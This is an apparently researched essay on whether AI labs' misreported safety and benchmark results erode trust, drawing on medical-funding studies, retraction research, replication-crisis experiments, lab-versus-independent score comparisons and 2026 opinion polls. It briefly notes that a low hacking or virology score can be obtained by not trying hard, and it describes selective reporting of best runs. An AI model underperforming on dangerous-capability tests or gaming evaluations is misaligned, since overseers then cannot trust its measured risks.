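Reading a system card differs from playing a laboratory game with small stakes, and professional researchers may be warier than the players were. But readers of system cards seldom get the repeated feedback that might teach them to be more skeptical, and the public may never learn what a lab left out. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

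A missing detail is no reason to suspect a particular lab when nearly everyone, careful or unreliable, leaves it out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked at 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 202 of them, or 95%, lacked at least one of two basic settings needed to repeat the test: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the limit on their length. OpenAI can't be responsible for most of these gaps, since only 27 of the 213 results were its own. An omission is stronger grounds for suspicion when the lab's rivals publish the missing detail, or when the lab itself published it for its previous model.

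### How physicians treat trials that companies paid for

Doctors often have to judge research by companies that profit from the results. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how they do this by showing 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of made-up trials of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The summaries listed the funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or listed no funder. Each doctor read three summaries, which together covered three levels of rigour and all three kinds of funding, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*.

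The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the most rigorous trials. But when trials were equally rigorous, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less willing to act on them, even if the trials were large and well designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School, this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funder.

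The doctors knew that the trials were made up and that the study was about funding, which may have encouraged them to show how alert they were. Two later experiments hid their purpose and found no such discount.

In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real trials, all with company funding and a conclusion in favour of the drug. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both the name and the trial authors' financial ties to industry. Compared with doctors who saw neither, average confidence in the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher among those who saw only the company's name and 0.4 points lower among those who saw both. Chance could easily explain both differences. But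 the experiment was only big enough to detect a large effect, and its results are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points when doctors saw both.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 psychiatrists in the Netherlands read a summary of a made-up antipsychotic drug trial and rate its credibility. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same psychiatrists strongly agreed, with an average of 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results, but this general distrust did not noticeably lower their ratings of the trial.

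The findings may differ because the American doctors each saw three trials with different funders, which made the funding easy to compare, while the French and Dutch doctors saw only one trial. If so, someone who reads a single system card may not discount it at all, even if they would tell a pollster that they don't trust AI companies. A researcher who sees the lab's score next to an outside evaluator's score is more likely to discount the lab's.

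The Dutch psychiatrists did react to the trial's result, rating the version in which the new drug failed to beat the existing one 5.10 for credibility and the version in which it succeeded 4.29. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew that journals publish too many positive results. A reader of system cards could likewise reasonably believe Anthropic more readily when it raises its rating of a risk than when it lowers one. In exploratory comparisons, psychiatrists with research experience rated the trial's credibility 0.6 points lower than the others did, and those who had recently met a drug company's sales representative rated it 0.63 points higher.

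All three experiments measured how doctors treat a source with an interest in the result. None tested what happens when doctors learn that a company has misreported a result.

### What happens to a scientist's other papers after a retraction

Retractions bear more directly on this question. A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper, and it can result from fraud or an honest mistake. In either case, other scientists have to decide how much to trust the author's other work.

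Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, used citations to measure how much researchers discount an author's other work after a retraction. They looked only at unretracted articles that the author had published before the retraction. Because citations to most papers fall as the papers age, Azoulay and colleagues compared these authors with similar ones who had no retraction. After a retraction, citations to the author's earlier work dropped by 10% on average relative to the comparison group.

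The retraction did not change the quality of the author's earlier articles. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that other scientists inferred the author's work had been mediocre all along, which is the same reasoning as in the worked example. Retractions may also harm colleagues who had nothing to do with the paper, but the drop discussed here affected the author's own articles.

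Citations measure use, and people use work they have doubts about, so a 10% drop in citations can't be compared directly with the example, in which belief in the lab's carefulness fell from 90% to 36%. Some scientists will not have heard about the retraction. Others will have checked the earlier result themselves, or seen someone else repeat it, and have no reason to stop citing it. Some citations are critical. A scientist could also lose half her confidence in an article and still cite it because it is the only one on the subject.

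That last problem would be worse for AI labs. Researchers who write about Claude or Gemini have to cite the lab's own documents even if they believe little of what is in them, so steady citation of a system card would be poor evidence that anyone trusts it.

### Is the discount justified?

The American doctors' behaviour started an argument. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012), a post on the same journal's blog, defended the doctors. Those who run a trial make many decisions that would not fit into an eight-page article, let alone a summary. A company may never publish its failed trials, may compare its drug with a weak alternative, or may promote a secondary result because it came out better than the main one.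 The published trial can still be large, randomised and blinded, so a reader who looks only at its rigour can miss these choices.

The Incidental Economist was more cautious. Doctors have good reason to discount company trials if hidden problems are more common in them. But governments and universities have interests too, and famous examples of bad company research don't prove that hidden problems are more common in company trials, let alone by how much.

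*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, partly answers this by comparing studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by their manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

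This supports the sceptical doctors, since it suggests that the funder's identity carries information that a trial's visible quality does not. It also suggests a limit to the discount, because a doctor who threw out every company trial would be discarding mostly sound results. If 50 of every 100 independent studies are favourable, a ratio of 1.27 implies about 64 of every 100 company studies. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, it would account for about one in five favourable company results. The true share could be smaller, because companies may choose to test the products most likely to work.

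Cochrane's reviewers also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies. Critics said the same about the labs' biology tests in 2025. The reviewers found only four papers on harms, the nearest equivalent to a lab's safety results, and could not tell from them whether sponsorship made a difference.

One misreport could justify lowering confidence in an AI lab's other results more than in a drug company's. Researchers who run a drug trial usually have to register it in advance, so others can notice if the results never appear. There is no such record of an AI lab's unpublished safety tests.

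### How often labs' own scores are off

If labs' published scores were usually wrong, a reader should have started with much less than 90% confidence. Epoch AI, a research group, checked labs' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, against results from its own runs. It used one model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025.

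| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
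| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was larger than chance could explain, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the seven developers that published a score reported a higher one than Epoch measured, and the seven published scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. If labs were equally likely to report too high or too low a score, at least six of seven would be too high about one time in 16, so this is at most weak evidence of exaggeration.

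Epoch's comparison could not have caught a small exaggeration. Its own scores have a margin of error of several points, so a lab would have had to add roughly 4 to 6 points before the difference stood out. A lab can gain almost that much without lying, by running a test several times and publishing only the best result. If repeated runs typically land about 3 points above or below a model's true score, which fits the "few percentage points" of noise that OpenAI described to Forlini, the best of five runs would overstate the score by about 3.5 points on average.

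Llama 4 Maverick's result also shows that a score that holds up on one test proves little about a lab. Meta's GPQA figure held up, so a reader who checked only those science questions would have found nothing wrong. Yet Yann LeCun said the team had fudged the model family's scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the problem was in LM Arena, a ranking that rewards a pleasing conversational style. Meta had entered a specially tuned "experimental" version of Maverick that differed substantially from the public one.

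Other comparisons have found bigger gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites 2024 research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them because developers often don't say which settings they used.

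SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a fellowship project, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair for the same model on the same test. The developers' own scores were 5.0 points higher on average, and American and Chinese labs did not differ significantly. This estimate covers much more than Epoch's eight models, but it is less reliable. The project used a language model to match names across databases, and its own audit listed 27 problems with the method. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* also presents a pair of scores only 0.2 points apart as typical of the average gap, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0.

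Even a true average gap of 5 points would not show that labs cheat. On tests of long tasks, the software around the model matters more than any other part of the set-up. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing this software alone moved GPT-5's score on a programming test by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. More recently, software built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Outside testers also make mistakes. Many reach a model through another company's servers, which may cut its answers short or return errors that count as wrong answers. So when a lab reports a higher score than an outside tester, the lab's score may be the better measure of what the model can do.

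Independent checkers can also have ties to the labs they check. Epoch developed FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which OpenAI later revised the scores in its Astra announcement. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Anyone can repeat the GPQA comparison, so this doesn't cast doubt on it, but it is a reason to want more than one checker.

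*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download, and found that only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the 40, the developers copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different.

A good record on tests like GPQA should raise a reader's confidence in a lab's safety results only a little. Labs know that outsiders will rerun the popular performance tests within weeks, so they have a strong reason to report those scores accurately. Labs also want high scores in mathematics to impress customers, but a low score on a hacking or virology test makes a model look harmless, and a lab can get one simply by not trying very hard. Epoch's comparison looked for scores that were too high, while the worry with tests for danger is that scores are too low.

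## What happens to public trust when people learn that scientists erred or cheated?

Unlike doctors and academics, most people don't judge research for a living, and they will learn from a headline, if at all, that a lab misreported a safety result. The closest evidence on how they react comes from psychology. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published the results of repeating 100 of their field's studies, and only about a third to a half of the original findings held up. People often cite that low rate as an example of psychology's "replication crisis", and researchers have tested how such news affects public trust.

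### When a whole field's results don't hold up

*Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reports five studies that Wingen conducted with Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich. The researchers recruited 1,451 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. All five studies used the same questions to measure trust on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether people trust psychologists to do what is right.

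In the first study, people read a short description of the 2015 project and guessed how many of the 100 findings had held up. The average guess was 61. People who guessed higher also tended to trust psychologists more (a correlation of 0.33), but that may only be because trusting people guess higher. So in the other four studies, the researchers gave people the figure and randomly assigned them to read different versions of the text.

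| Study | What people read | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 of 100 findings held up | 4.63 |
| 2 | 61 held up | 4.94 |
| 2 | 83 held up | 5.26 |
| 3 | 39 held up | 4.66 |
| 3 | 39 held up, but psychology has since become more open | 4.80 |
| 3 | 83 held up | 5.27 |
| 4 | 39 held up, with no explanation | 4.76 |
| 4 | 39 held up, because of factors that are hard to control | 4.80 |
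| 4 | 39 held up, because of bad research practices | 4.45 |
| 5 | 39 held up | 4.35 |
| 5 | 39 held up, and 41 after reforms | 4.32 |
| 5 | 39 held up, and 83 after reforms | 4.54 |

In the second study, people who read the worst figure trusted psychologists 0.63 points less than people who read the best one. This is about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the best figure would trust psychologists more about 64% of the time. The gap was almost the same in the third study.

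This comparison probably exaggerates the harm that bad news does. People expected about 61 findings to hold up, so reading that 83 did was good news. The group that read 39 trusted psychologists only 0.31 points less than the group that read 61, and chance could explain that difference. Trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even in the group with the worst news.

The researchers also tried to restore trust, but nothing clearly worked. In the third study, telling people that psychologists now share their data and announce their plans in advance regained only 0.14 of the 0.61 points lost. In the fifth, people read about an invented follow-up project in which 83 of 100 newer findings held up, and they trusted psychologists only 0.19 points more than people who had read nothing about reforms. Both gains could be due to chance.

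But these studies could easily have missed a useful repair. The third study had only an 80% chance of detecting a repair that restored three-quarters of the lost trust, and Wingen accepts that smaller benefits remain possible.

The questions in these studies were about psychologists in general. Anvari and Lakens (2018) asked separately about past and future research. Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) report in *The “replication crisis” in the public eye* that news of failed replications lowered trust in past research but apparently not in future research. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022) note in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* that people who read about reforms trusted future research less. Perhaps a list of reforms made the problem look bigger than they had imagined.

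Customers of an AI lab mostly care about its next model, while a misreport concerns an earlier one. If people judge the two separately, as they did with psychology, they might trust the lab's next system card more than they should, because it may come from the same team under the same executives, whereas new psychologists can replace old ones.

Longer explanations may also work differently from the short texts in these experiments. Wingen mentions a one-hour lecture on the crisis after which students' attitudes to psychology stayed fairly stable, though Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues point out that the students trusted psychology's results less. Later experiments give more reason to think trust can be repaired. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* tested a detailed video about reforms, which raised trust in researchers. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller,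 Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) found that self-criticism also raised trust in researchers.

### When one researcher's result fails

An AI lab's misreport has a named author, so experiments about a single researcher may be a closer match. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2020) asked 484 people, mostly Germans, to judge a study after an attempt to repeat it. People rated the study less credible and the researcher less trustworthy when the attempt failed than when it succeeded. The outcome accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in ratings, which psychologists usually call a large effect.

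It made no meaningful difference whether the original lab or another one had repeated the study, whereas in the worked example about AI labs it mattered a great deal who found the error. A researcher who repeats her own study and publishes the failure is doing something similar to admitting a mistake, but participants in this experiment gave her little credit for it.

Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues gave 360 working adults a made-up news article about a psychologist whose finding had either held up or failed. The failure had large effects on ratings of the psychologist, including competence, likability and integrity. The psychologist's gender made no difference, although the researchers had expected readers to judge women more harshly than men for a failure. A second experiment with students produced the same results.

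The drop in perceived integrity is odd, because a failed replication doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. The first result may have been a fluke, or the second team may have run the study slightly differently. Yet an earlier experiment by Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) had a similar result. People rated a researcher's ability and ethics lower after a failed replication than when they knew nothing about replication, and higher after a successful one.

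An AI lab that publishes a wrong score because of a bug may lose some of its reputation for honesty as well as for skill. Some suspicion is reasonable when the cause is unknown, but people who suspect dishonesty after every error will be unfair to careful labs.

### Fraud compared with honest error

The fourth of Wingen's studies comes closest to a direct comparison. One group read that psychologists report selectively, repeating experiments until they get a surprising effect and leaving the duller results unpublished. Another group read that small differences between people or procedures can change a result and that researchers can't control them all. The first group trusted psychologists 0.35 points less than the second.

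People who got no explanation were almost as trusting as those who got the innocent one. This fits with Jin and colleagues' finding that people are not suspicious enough about what others leave out. The result would give a lab that had reported selectively a reason to say nothing about the cause. The evidence is weak, though, because chance could explain the difference between the selective-reporting group and the group with no explanation. Anvari and Lakens found that news of bad research practices harmed trust about as much as news of failed replications.

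In *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* (2021), Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson randomly assigned 4,497 American adults to read one of five edited news stories. One was about a retraction of dishonest claims about eating behaviour, and another described an "alarming increase" in retractions as a sign that science was broken. A third was about psychologists trying to make their studies more reliable. The other two were about a leukaemia treatment and, for comparison, baseball.

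All three stories about problems lowered trust in scientists, but only slightly. The story that science was broken lowered it most, and the story about the cheat lowered it less. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Nuance can help keep science ‘crises’ in context* suggests this is because the blame in a fraud story at least falls on one bad actor.

The fraud story was about one scientist and the other was about science as a whole, so the difference in their effects doesn't show that the public minds fraud less than error. Ophir and Jamieson also measured trust in scientists generally. A reader could stop believing the cheat and still trust other scientists. An AI lab that fakes a result is in the position of the cheat, so the small effect on trust in other scientists is weak evidence of how much trust the lab itself would lose.

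*How does a fraud scandal impact trust in science?* (Eliezer, Garzon and Goulart, 2024) describes a planned experiment with Brazilian students who had entered an economics competition. One group would read about fraud allegations against two well-known behavioural scientists, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. A second group would also read how investigators had gathered the evidence and how institutions had responded. The plan includes a follow-up survey and questions about other fields of research, which most of these experiments lack. But neither version describes an honest mistake, so this design can't separate the effects of fraud from those of error either.

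### Most people never hear about it

Participants in experiments are all told about failures in science. To find out how many people hear about them in ordinary life, Mede and colleagues used a representative telephone survey of 1,008 people in Germany, conducted in August 2018, three years after the 100-study project made headlines. More than 75% had not heard of replication failures in the field they were asked about (biology, economics, medicine or psychology). The true share may be higher, since some people claim to recognise things they have never heard of.

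Most people were not troubled when the interviewer told them about the failures. Only 17.9% agreed that the failures show you can't trust science, while 65% agreed that repeating studies shows science has quality control. About 80% agreed that errors and corrections are part of science.

The survey is consistent with the experiments. Someone whose trust falls from 5.3 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale still trusts psychologists more than they distrust them, and would probably reject the claim that you can't trust science. The interviewers had also explained that repeating studies is a normal part of research and avoided the word "crisis". Newspaper readers often read a harsher account. In an earlier analysis of news articles that called science broken or in crisis, only 29% indicated that science corrects itself, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Jamieson directs.

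When few people hear about a scandal, it has little effect on the public's average trust. If a quarter of the population hears some bad news and their trust falls by 0.6 points on the 7-point scale, roughly the largest gap in Wingen's experiments, the national average falls by only 0.15 points. A scandal at an AI lab that was reported only in specialist newsletters would have even less effect, however serious it was.

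Some people reacted more strongly than the average. Supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party, tended to agree that the failures showed science was untrustworthy, averaging 3.52 on a 5-point scale against 2.61 for everyone else. They were not significantly more likely to have heard about the failures before the call, so Mede and colleagues suspect that many of them used the news to justify distrust they already felt.

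Ophir and Jamieson found a similar split in the United States. Among people who already trusted science, those who thought the problem stories were typical were more likely to believe that science corrects itself, while among people with little trust in science, those who thought so were less likely to believe it. Dolan (2025), in *How social media twists retracted COVID-19 papers, fueling mistrust in science*, describes people treating corrections as further reasons for distrust. A lab's correction of a system card could likewise reassure people who already trust the lab and confirm the suspicions of those who don't.

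### Losing trust without changing a decision

People can trust research less and carry on as before. In Ophir and Jamieson's experiment, the stories about problems had no effect on support for funding science.

A newer experiment found a similar gap between what people think of research and what they do with it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short descriptions of made-up criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that favoured the defendant. The 360 people in the final samples, half of whom had doctorates, rated the defendant's guilt and their confidence in the research on 100-point scales.

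Larger samples made people much more confident. In one pair of tests, increasing the sample size from about 10 people to about 1,000 raised laypeople's average confidence rating from 53 to 68 and that of people with doctorates from 43 to 70. But sample size had no clear effect on how guilty either group thought the defendant was. People may have ignored the research when deciding on guilt. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no version without any research.

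Laypeople also failed to respond to two stronger safeguards. They rated preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, at 60.45 and the others at 60.44. They gave no extra credit to a finding that had held up when researchers repeated the study, although people with doctorates did. Everyone had passed a test on what these terms meant, so ignorance of the vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

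This is discouraging for an AI lab that hopes to win public trust by announcing its safety tests in advance. It also conflicts with what people say they care about. In a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults, reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said that open data and methods matter in deciding whether to believe a finding, and 63% said the same about disclosing who paid for it. These safeguards differ from preregistration, and Wiechert and colleagues cite German experiments in which sharing data and materials did raise trust, as well as other experiments in which openness had no effect or a negative one.

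### Would people react the same way to an AI lab?

These experiments are about scientists, most of whom work for universities and have no product to sell. The results give good reason to expect that news of a misreport would also lower trust in an AI lab, but the drop could be much larger or smaller.

Experiments probably overstate how long the damage from a single story would last, because most participants answered questions within minutes of reading a text, before they had time to forget it. *Does a Scientific Breakthrough Increase Confidence in Science?* tracked American opinion after heavy news coverage of the first human trial of a Zika vaccine in August 2016. People paid more attention to Zika news for at least six weeks, but their extra trust in science lasted only two. Bad news may affect trust for longer than good news does, and a lab that faces a lawsuit will be in the news repeatedly.

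The experiments about psychology as a field probably understate how much trust a lab loses when it misreports. Most psychologists had nothing to do with the failed studies, and people may have taken that into account. In Wingen's second study, the news accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust, compared with about 15% in Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme's experiment about one researcher. The two experiments asked different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A company is also harder to excuse than a field, because its executives can decide what it publishes.

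Psychologists also benefited from uncovering the problem themselves, which many of the Germans in the survey saw as a sign of quality control. An AI lab gets no such credit when a journalist or an outside evaluator catches its misreporting.

The experiments mostly describe unreliable results, and a lie would probably damage trust more. Their findings may be about right for a bug in a marking script but may understate the damage from a score that a manager made up. The only evidence here of how much the difference matters is the 0.35-point gap in Wingen's fourth study, and even that study compared selective reporting with bad luck. None of these experiments compared a company's invented safety result with an honest mistake by the same company.

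On the other hand, an AI lab may have less trust to lose. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, and found that a conflict of interest reduces trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30% on average. A lab that tests its own product has an obvious conflict of interest. In the worked example, one false report lowered a reader's confidence that the lab was careful from 90% to 36%, a drop of 54 points. A reader who began at 20% would fall to about 1.5%, a drop of less than 19 points. So a small drop in polled trust after a scandal could mean that people forgave the lab, or that they had never believed it.

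## Has misreporting lowered public trust in AI companies?

Polls show that few people trust AI companies, and by one measure trust fell slightly in 2026. But trust was already low before the best-known cases of misreporting, and people have had plenty of other reasons to turn against AI. Polls rarely show why people hold the views they do.

### How much people trust AI companies

The largest survey is Anthropic's (2026), for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has little reason to make its own industry look bad, although the result supports the mandatory outside testing that it now recommends.

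Polls with slightly different questions get higher figures. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question covers every business that uses AI, so bad experiences with a bank's chatbot, for example, could lower the figure. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) puts confidence in tech leaders at 33% in November 2026, lower than for the other groups in the survey.

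These figures come from different questions, so they don't show that trust rose from 15% to 33% in a year. They also don't measure whether people believe what a lab publishes about its safety tests. Someone could believe every number in a system card and still not want the company to decide how people use AI.

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can affect the results more than months of news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a few weeks later. Half the people in the first poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in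 the second took a position.

In a British YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. Among daily AI users, 41% had a favourable opinion and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of non-users had an unfavourable opinion. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

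### Whom people trust to judge safety

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is the poll that comes closest to asking about labs' safety claims. On June 18 and 19, 2026, it asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose the model's developer, Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

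Many members of the public may never have heard of Anthropic. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that only 51% of people had heard of its model Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. A false statement in Claude's system card is unlikely to change the opinions of people who haven't heard of Claude.

Verasight's question made people choose between the company and the government. Anthropic's survey also offered independent experts, who did more than twice as well as the federal government. Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 72% said independent experts should test AI products for safety. But Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety, and one in five people weren't sure.

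In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents wanted the law to make companies publish their safety-test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9% said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% said they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is doubt about the companies' benevolence, which people can have without believing that anyone has published a false result.

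### Has trust fallen?

Only polls that repeat a question can show whether opinion has changed. Besides Gallup's, such polls include Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about businesses, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which asked about AI itself. Reuters/Ipsos also repeated two questions about AI's effects, one reported by The Straits Times and the other by CNA in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

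| Poll and answer | Earlier result | Later result | Cases that came to light in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 | LeCun's remarks on Llama 4; the Midas Project's first complaint |
| Quinnipiac University: businesses aren't transparent enough about their use of AI | About the same in April 2025 | 76% in March 2026 | LeCun's remarks on Llama 4; the Midas Project's first complaint |
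| Rutgers University: confident that AI will act in the public interest | 46% in late 2024 | 46% in July 2026 | Llama 4; Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report; the Hugging Face attack, partway through the later poll |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times: AI's effect on society is negative | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 | The Astra figures |
| Reuters/Ipsos, on CNA: AI could get out of control and endanger humanity | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 | The Hugging Face attack; Anthropic's three incidents; the Astra figures |

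Trust in companies fell on only one of these questions, Gallup's, and it remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, before any of these cases. It fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Gallup published the results around July 29, when Semafor reported them. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only eight days earlier, so Gallup had probably finished most or all of its interviews before the disclosure. If so, the summer's incidents can't explain the fall.

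Quinnipiac's results count somewhat against misreporting as the cause. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, but people were no more likely to call businesses secretive. However, three-quarters already did, which left limited room for an increase. The question was also about whether businesses disclose that they use AI, not whether labs report their tests honestly.

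The September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll came after the Astra figures, but a poll of 1,277 people can easily move 3 points by chance. Other polling from the same weeks moved the opposite way. The share with an unfavourable view of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in early October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

A flat trend doesn't rule out harm from misreporting. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% while confidence in AI stayed at 46%. If using AI makes people like it more, growing use could have offset a loss of confidence from another cause.

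### Other reasons to turn against AI

Fear of job loss is the most obvious other explanation for the distrust. It was the most common of 20 fears in Anthropic's survey, with 64% of Americans worried about it. In Gallup's poll, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by 10 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This doesn't prove that fear for jobs caused the distrust, but it fits the timing at least as well as misreporting does.

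People also object to the data centres that run AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one built in their community and 24% supported it. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason. Some people may therefore tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies because of their electricity bills, even if they have never heard of a system card.

Among the people in Just Capital's survey who supported slowing or pausing AI development, 21% named data privacy and security as the concern they most wanted addressed. 20% named safety, which included losing control of AI, and 10% named job losses.

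Party politics has moved opinion in both directions. Average confidence stayed flat in the Rutgers surveys, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Axios (2026) reports a similar split over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. News of a misreport might affect one party's supporters more than the other's, but it seems unlikely to make either group more confident. The change of president seems a more likely explanation.

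The effect of misreporting on trust is hardest to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than for any other danger. The Hugging Face attack makes that fear reasonable whether or not OpenAI described the attack honestly. Labs' own warnings can also alarm people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll from the next month in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, a view people could hold even if labs reported every result honestly.

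### AI scientists had a trust problem before Llama 4

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of scientists in general, including on whether scientists correct their mistakes. For its *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), 779 adults answered questions about AI scientists in February 2024, and 1,547 answered questions about scientists in general that month or the previous November.

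| Opinion | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| They are trustworthy | 28% | 59% |
| They are competent | 49% | 70% |
| They often take responsibility for their mistakes | 20% | 29% |
| Peer review often catches their mistakes | 29% | 41% |
| They often act to prevent further fraud after a case comes to light | 29% | 37% |

(For the last three rows, "often" means the top two points on a five-point scale.)

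Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, report that the public rated AI scientists lower than other scientists on every question. The gap was much larger for trustworthiness than for taking responsibility for mistakes. In February 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness and other scientists 3.56. For taking responsibility for mistakes, the averages were 2.85 and 2.96, both below the midpoint of the scale. The survey from a year earlier showed the same pattern.

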